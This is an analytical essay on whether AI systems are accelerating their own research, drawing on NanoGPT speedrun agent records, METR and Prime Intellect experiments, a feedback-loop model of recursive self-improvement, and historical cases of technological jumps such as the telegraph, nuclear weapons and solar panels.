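By April 2026, the NanoGPT speedrun's official history credited four records to AI agents, each alongside a human. METR names the agents as Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, which research teams had built for this kind of work. Locus and Aster sped up low-level code, while Hiverge improved how the chips divide the training work. Station adjusted the learning rate and began training on shorter pieces of text. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one setting, a bug that human contestants had missed for months.

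METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but recent records set by humans look similar. The teams did not disclose how much compute their agents used, and nobody knows how many attempts failed. By August there was a fifth record, according to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), and the five together account for a fairly small share of the contest's progress.

To find out what such gains cost, METR (2026) gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve the record from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

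METR estimates from interviews with two leading contestants that a person needs about 16 hours to gain 1%, which costs roughly $2,500 in labour. At that rate, $10,000 would buy about 4%. The agents still matched human labour on budgets up to about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, before their returns flattened. These break-even points depend heavily on the estimated human cost, which leaves out earlier research that contestants drew on. If a 1% gain costs $10,000 of human work, the break-even points rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

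The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept and singled out GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. But the maintainer described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports on a larger effort by the AI company Prime Intellect. The company entered a separate track in which contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. Over two weeks, agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 runs. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

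The agents were good at searching settings and combining known methods. In one session, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Human contestants beat the agents' earlier results, and the agents regained the lead by building on methods those contestants had published. Prime Intellect's staff also intervened about 100 times. The agents tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. Removing harmful ones later saved about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human record.

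### Faster progress in some fields

METR also compared the rate of discovery in several other fields before and after January 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 up to 5 August. AI systems found at least 18 of the 39. But seven measures of progress in optimization showed no clear change in pace, including the speedrun, the strength of a chess program and the speed of commercial software for planning problems.

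People in all these fields could use the same models, so a common cause does not guarantee that everything speeds up together. Language models may be better suited to finding vulnerabilities, or people may have spent more on it. METR also warns that AI companies may keep their own improvements secret, in which case public records would miss some of the acceleration that matters most here.

### What the companies report

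Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development. Both findings can be true if Claude mainly replaces human work, or if progress depends on something Claude can't supply, such as compute for experiments.

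Other measures have similar problems. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. METR notes that its own survey of technical workers found a gain of about twofold, and that both surveys came with advice to treat the results cautiously. Anthropic also reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa has argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies researchers are more than twice as productive. In a simple model he built, also summarized there, AI systems automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Kwa's case for gradual progress is therefore compatible with large changes soon.

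Randomized experiments would give better evidence. METR's *研究笔记*, the Chinese edition of its notes, lists a November 2026 pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up the same training program.

### A model of the feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI systems could keep accelerating their own progress without growth in human staff or compute. In its basic model, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed for a given capability halves. Higher efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers raise efficiency further.

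The result depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

*a* + *bc* > 1,

where

- *a* is the direct effect of efficiency on the speed of further improvement, which is small if good ideas become harder to find
- *b* is the effect of AI capability on the speed of improvement
- *c* is the effect of efficiency on AI capability.

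If the total is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If it is 0.8, each takes about 15% longer. At exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. Growth would look almost the same for years at 0.99 as at 1.01, so crossing 1 would not itself cause a jump.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the strength of the loop. They define research effort as the combined contribution of people, AI systems and compute for experiments, and rearrange the condition as

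return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the ECI, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72). For the loop to sustain itself, each extra ECI point must therefore increase research effort by about 15% (1/6.5).

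Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive between the two releases, their productivity rose by about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

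The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed return to research. With the other assumptions unchanged, Anson Ho's guess of tenfold software progress a year roughly doubles the strength of the loop:

| Gain in researchers' productivity over 16 ECI points | Strength of loop if efficiency triples each year | Strength if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |
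| 12 times | 1.01 | 2.12 |

The self-reported fourfold gain would then put the loop above the threshold. But Ho's figure includes better data and some gains that may depend on growing compute. Raising researchers' productivity also increases total research effort by a smaller factor, because experiments need compute too. Averaging over all 16 points introduces a different bias. If all of the fourfold gain came with the last nine, the loop would have been at the threshold during that period even on the lower estimate of software progress.

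Some evidence suggests that the loop is strengthening. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But that growth is itself an increase in research effort, so it lowers the estimated return to research unless efficiency gains have also sped up.

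### Bottlenecks and money

AI systems may improve some parts of training much faster than others. If two necessary steps use equal amounts of compute, making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and even eliminating its compute use cuts the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce temporary growth spurts, which end when the slower part limits overall progress. According to a company announcement that METR quotes, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms, sped up one important piece of code for the Gemini models by 23%, but this reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%.

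Better AI also raises revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Together, these revenue loops and the research loop could cause an acceleration that neither would cause alone. With the research loop at 0.56, the revenue loops would have to supply the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated the revenue loops, but expect them to work more slowly than the research loop. Chips are especially likely to lag behind software, because factories take years to build.

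### Algorithms that wait for compute

The basic model assumes that a more efficient algorithm is equally useful at any scale. The history of the transformer suggests otherwise, since its advantage over the LSTM seems to have grown with training compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast two simple formulas for capability *C*, where *T* is training compute:

- *C* = *A* × *T*
- *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

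Under the first, researchers can raise capability without limit by improving *A*, while under the second, better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 doesn't increase it any more.

The second formula also implies that some gains from better algorithms could be delayed until compute grows. If *A* is already 1,000 when compute grows from 100 to 1,000, capability rises a hundredfold to 1,000,000, whereas it would rise only tenfold if *A* were still 100. If AI systems did research faster than companies could build data centres, capability might therefore stay almost unchanged for a time and then rise much more with each new data centre. Compute usually grows about 4.5-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes around 18 months, and most of the delayed gains would still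 arrive gradually unless one company opened an unusually large site.

The formula is deliberately extreme, and the appendix gives a reason to doubt that it describes the future. Developers may have found algorithms that work best in large training runs because they were planning such runs. They had little reason to look for methods that work best with fixed compute. Some academic laboratories already look for such methods, and AI systems could start doing so too.

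### The case for fast acceleration

Forethought argues that AI systems could soon take over software research and rapidly accelerate progress inside data centres, even while the supply of compute grows slowly. It accepts that data will cause delays.

Developers now improve training data largely by drawing on what people already know. Once AI systems do better work than human experts, the systems will have to produce better examples themselves. Today's models have also learned about transformers from a vast number of human-written articles and programs. When AI systems invent a replacement, there will be no such body of human writing about it, and they may understand the new method less well than the old one.

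But Forethought expects these problems to lengthen every stage of progress by about the same proportion. If successive stages would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, a 50% delay makes them 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. The argument fails if the percentage delay keeps growing. If delays multiplied the three stages by 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons for expecting a constant percentage delay, such as AI systems' ability to set hard problems and check the answers, but nobody has measured it.

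The forecast also depends on whether progress in AI research spreads to other work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible acceleration confined to tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Forethought answers that learning algorithms transfer between subjects much better than trained models do. For example, a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. No existing algorithm learns from as few examples as people need, but if AI systems found one, companies could use it to train models for most jobs with a few months of recordings.

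Forethought considers scale-dependent improvements a more serious obstacle than data, and concedes that they "could very plausibly block" the acceleration. If holding training compute constant halved the rate of efficiency improvement, the return to research would also halve, and the strength of 1.18 in the table above would fall to 0.59. Earlier work by Forethought found a slowdown of about this size for a model held at a small, fixed amount of compute.

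Ho, writing for Epoch AI, also leans towards thinking that limited compute will prevent a runaway acceleration, but he gives about a 15% chance to software progress of five orders of magnitude in one year. He suggests that better data could get around this limit, because companies might improve their reinforcement learning tasks without larger training runs.

Forecasters disagree about how likely even a moderate acceleration is. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked about a tripling in the growth of effective compute over some two-year period before 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave it 8%. A tripling would fit six years of progress at the old rate into two years. If nobody measured AI in between, this would appear as a jump four years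 ahead of the earlier trend, well below AI Impacts' threshold of ten.

### Testing the two views

The most informative test would be to measure how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves when training compute and human staff stay constant but the AI systems doing the research get better. If each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, AI research is accelerating itself without larger training runs. If the doublings speed up only in projects whose training compute is also growing, compute is the bottleneck, and progress will depend on how fast companies can build data centres.

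The speedrun already comes close to this test, since its chips, training text and target stay fixed. But its contestants change from year to year, and a result from such a small model may not hold at the frontier. Ho recommends larger experiments, including ones that limit the compute available to researchers. AI companies could do more by publishing efficiency estimates at several scales, along with their spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to release these figures, among others.

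## Other technologies: which jumped and which improved gradually

Kwa's fourth premise was that most technologies never have a moment like the invention of the laser or the telegraph. His argument also implies that technologies with many sources of improvement progress more smoothly than others. History supports the first claim fairly well but gives little support to the second.

### Ten large jumps

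AI Impacts gathered possible examples of sudden progress from its own staff, online searches and suggestions from the public. It then looked for a measurable trend in each case, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred years. Many of these came from sparse or noisy records. Only 12 trends had a large jump that clearly departed from earlier progress, and ten events produced all of these:

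| Event | Date | Measure | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
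| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Two thirds of the trends had no clear large jump, although AI Impacts had picked them because they seemed likely to have one. That supports Kwa's premise. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general, but it studied some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps in them.

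An average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a clear large jump in any given year, yet such jumps supplied 14% of all progress. The second figure is more relevant to AGI. If AGI requires some unknown level of ability, the chance that AI reaches it during a jump depends on how much of the progress comes from jumps, since a single jump can pass many levels at once. Grace wrote that the study had made her think discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, though still not very common.

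Neither figure covers jumps of less than ten years, so the study can't show how often technologies make jumps like the seven-year one in Ruthenis's scenario.

### The telegraph

Until 1858, ships carried every message between Europe and North America. The first transatlantic cable took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words, and it failed after six weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a 140-character message (about 25 words), which the cable could send in roughly four hours. That was about 56 times as fast as a ship, but a ship was faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

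The jump of 2,085 years fits a linear trend in which ships gained about 2.6% of their 1858 speed each year (55 ÷ 0.026 ≈ 2,100). If ship speeds had instead compounded at 2.6% a year, the cable would have been only about 157 years ahead of the trend.

The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends on the assumed trend. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which is about 400 years of progress if ships grow exponentially. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and if that trend is extended, the jump is only 11 to 13 years of progress.

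A broader measure of communication shows no jump at all. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the amount of information a system can carry per second by the distance it can carry it. Between 1840 and 2015, this product never rose more than ten years ahead of trend, provided the trend allows for accelerating growth. With ordinary exponential growth, optical fibre would count as a jump of 27 years. (AI Impacts has since found errors in this study, but thinks they probably don't affect the conclusion.)

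### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, a further 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and estimates the jump at about 7,000 years of progress. It attributes the jump mainly to nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones, and less to the critical mass needed for a chain reaction.

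Explosive power per dollar did not clearly improve. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. By 1946, each additional atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considered why value for money might improve more smoothly than power. One possible explanation is that people start a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, when it is only slightly better than the alternatives. But this doesn't fit nuclear weapons, which most physicists had not thought possible a few years earlier. Another explanation is that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and find many small ones.

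Grace also noted that price per ton might be the wrong measure. One plane could deliver a nuclear bomb, while matching it with ordinary bombs took many planes and crews, so the full cost of an attack may have fallen abruptly. In the LessWrong discussion *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant objects to choosing measures and time periods that make historical jumps disappear. The objection is fair here because the danger a single plane posed to a city rose within a few years, regardless of the price of explosives.

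### The laser and other changes of slope

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* identifies a jump in 1943 with the argon flash, an explosive-powered lamp developed during the Manhattan Project. The argon flash was about 1,000 years ahead of the earlier trend, although Grace considers the earlier record too unclear to call the jump robust. AI Impacts does not count the first laser, in 1960, as a jump, even though lasers produce light in an entirely different way. It measured the laser against the much steeper trend that the argon flash had started, and by that standard the laser was less than ten years early.

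The laser's main effect was on the rate of progress, as the maximum intensity doubled about every four months for the next fifteen years. Other technologies also sped up sharply:

| Measure | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | 0.4% a year | About 90% a year | 160 |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 14 |
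| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years | 2.4 |

The ratio for light compares growth on a logarithmic scale. The study of light intensity gives the later rate as 190% a year, but this looks like a misprint for 1.9-fold growth a year. At 190%, intensity would have risen by a factor of about 10³⁰ in 65 years, while AI Impacts puts the best lasers at 10¹⁶ times the intensity of the argon flash.

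Grace found sharp changes in the rate of improvement in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. This counts against Kwa's doubt that well-funded technologies change their rate of improvement hugely. Ruthenis's scenario needs the rate to rise roughly eightfold, and four of these five cases reached that.

Some of them were not well funded to improve what AI Impacts measured. Few people before 1960 were trying to maximize light intensity, and Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought someone could have built one by about 1930. But governments were already spending heavily on fast aircraft when the Fairey Delta 2 set its airspeed record in 1956. The record came 19 years ahead of the trend and began the faster period in the table. Large budgets therefore don't rule out an eightfold change, though these cases come from a collection chosen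 for its jumps.

### What the jumps have in common

Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor both followed discoveries in basic science. The superconductor belonged to a new class of ceramics, first reported a year earlier, that superconducted at temperatures most physicists had thought impossible. But a new physical principle is a poor predictor of a jump. The laser also used a new principle and produced no jump by AI Impacts' measure, while the performance of particle accelerators rose smoothly.

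The kind of measure makes a bigger difference. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting unclear ones, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Designers can often set a record in one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles high, but the shell was small, the aim was poor and the barrel needed frequent replacement.

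Records for size were especially prone to jumps, because anyone with enough money can build something much bigger. One ship was five times the expected size, which put it about 400 years ahead of the trend. Training compute grows so fast that a training run five times the expected size would be only about one year ahead.

Other jumps occurred when a technology passed a threshold. Aeroplanes could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 mph, so with enough range it would have been only six years of progress ahead of the fastest ships. By the time aeroplanes had that range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as ships. Missiles also had to fly very fast to cross the ocean at all. Grace points out that anyone following the steady progress of rockets could have predicted the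 jump in the speed of weapons.

Ruthenis's examples of jumps were the car, the refrigerator, which nobody invented by improving cold cellars, and the spacecraft, which nobody invented by modifying planes. Kwa replied that performance probably improved continuously for cars and refrigerators. He thought cars less than doubled the rate at which long-distance travel in the United States was getting faster, since roads, ships and railways were improving too, though he allowed that railways themselves might have been a jump. Before good refrigerators, there were poor ones that contaminated the ice with ammonia, and before those, merchants shipped natural ice from Maine.

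Kwa gave no measurements for cars or refrigerators, and AI Impacts did not study them. But early versions of both could do a small part of the old technology's work, even if badly, so people could adopt them gradually. Aeroplanes and rockets were no use for crossing an ocean until they had the range to go all the way. People would presumably adopt a new AI architecture gradually if it were useful for some tasks early on, as attention was in translation before the transformer.

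AI Impacts also examined two trends in AI and found no jump of ten years in either. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its competitors' trend, but that trend had just two years of earlier data.

### Solar panels

The cost of solar panels fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt between 1980 and 2012, in 2015 dollars. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, divided this decline among its causes. They began with a formula for the cost per watt:

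cost = *k* / (*A* × *η* × *y*) × (silicon + other materials + factory costs).

Here *k* is a constant, *A* is the area of each silicon wafer, *η* is the share of sunlight the panel converts to electricity, and *y* is the share of panels without defects. The cost of silicon depends on its price and how much of it each wafer uses, and factory costs per panel fall as factories grow.

Because the factors multiply, the benefit of one improvement depends on the others. The team therefore credited each factor with the logarithm of its change, weighted by an average of the costs it affected over the period, so that the contributions add up to the whole decline:

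| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer defects | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

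Each cause supplied less than a quarter of the total, which is the pattern Kwa expects. The contributions were far less concentrated than in language models, where Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of reconstructed progress to the transformer.

The last column is measured in dollars, however, so it mostly reflects the period before 2001, when $25 of the $28 decline occurred. The later fall, from $4.08 to $1.08, was nearly a fourfold improvement and makes up 40% of the total decline on a logarithmic scale. If the two periods are weighted on that scale, larger factories and higher efficiency each account for roughly a fifth of the progress. Costs kept falling after efficiency gains had slowed because the main source of progress changed.

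The shares also depend on the cost formula. For 1980 to 2001, Nemet had earlier attributed 46% of the decline to larger factories, while Kavlak and her co-authors found 8%. He had assumed that all costs fall as factories grow, and he had left out materials other than silicon.

The calculation uses only three snapshots, so it can't show how smoothly costs fell. It misses a shortage between 2005 and 2008 that sharply raised the price of silicon. Over the longer run, though, costs have fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total capacity produced, a pattern that resembles a scaling law.

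In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, Green (2019) objects that the method leaves out chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. If he is right, a few chance events may have led to many of the separate contributions.

### Parts that depend on one another

*Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) models how such improvements accumulate. A technology has *n* components, and each interacts with *d* − 1 others, so an inventor who changes one must change the whole cluster of *d*. Each attempt gives every component in the cluster a new random cost, and the inventor keeps the changes only if the cluster's total cost falls.

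A simple case shows why progress slows. Suppose that new costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the cluster now costs *s*, which is at most 1. The chance that *d* new costs add up to less than *s* is

*s*ᵈ / *d*!.

Once the cluster's cost has halved, the chance of another success is 2ᵈ times smaller. After many attempts, the cost therefore falls roughly in proportion to

(number of attempts)^(−1/*d*).

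If components don't affect one another (*d* = 1), halving the cost requires doubling the total number of attempts. With clusters of three, the total must grow 8 times, and with clusters of ten, 1,024 times. The number of components matters much less, because doubling it only doubles the attempts needed to reach a given stage and doesn't change the factor for each further halving of the cost.

The number of components does affect how large the steps are. In the same simple case, a successful change lowers the cluster's cost by 1/(*d* + 1) on average. If all components cost about the same, the cluster accounts for *d*/*n* of the total, so the average step is

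*d* / (*n*(*d* + 1))

of the whole cost. With 100 components, this is between 0.5% and 1% for any *d*. More components make the steps smaller, while stronger dependence makes them rarer.

This result is the best theoretical support for Kwa's argument from the literature on other technologies. But it depends on the assumption that new costs always come from the same range. A discovery like nuclear fission changes that range, and the model does not cover replacing the old design with a new one. The model explains why a technology with many parts improves in small steps between such events, but not how often they occur.

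### Whether AI has more sources than other technologies

Whether the sources Kwa listed make AI unusual depends on how finely one divides them. The table for solar panels has eight causes, but one could split efficiency alone into better coatings, textured surfaces and many other changes. One could also combine causes, as Kavlak and colleagues do when they attribute higher efficiency, larger wafers and lower use of silicon to research and development. Together, these three made up 48% of the decline. One could therefore trace the progress of solar panels, or of AI, to dozens of small sources or a few large ones.

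The factors that drove progress also had common causes. Government policies that expanded the market for solar power encouraged companies to build larger factories and do more research. Investment in AI similarly supports work on chips, data and research.

Ships, aircraft and large bridges all appear among the jumps, even though they have many components that engineers can improve separately. Trends in products had about four times as many jumps as trends in basic physical quantities, such as the energy of a particle accelerator. Grace asked whether technologies with more parts improve more smoothly, and noted that the physical trends were not especially jumpy, though one might have expected them to be.

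The contrast between solar panels and these products may have more to do with what people measured. Cost per watt is close to what solar panel buyers care about, and it averages over everything that goes into a panel, while height and speed are single features. The nearest equivalent in AI would be the cost of doing a given task to a given standard, which is likely to change more smoothly than the best score on any one test.
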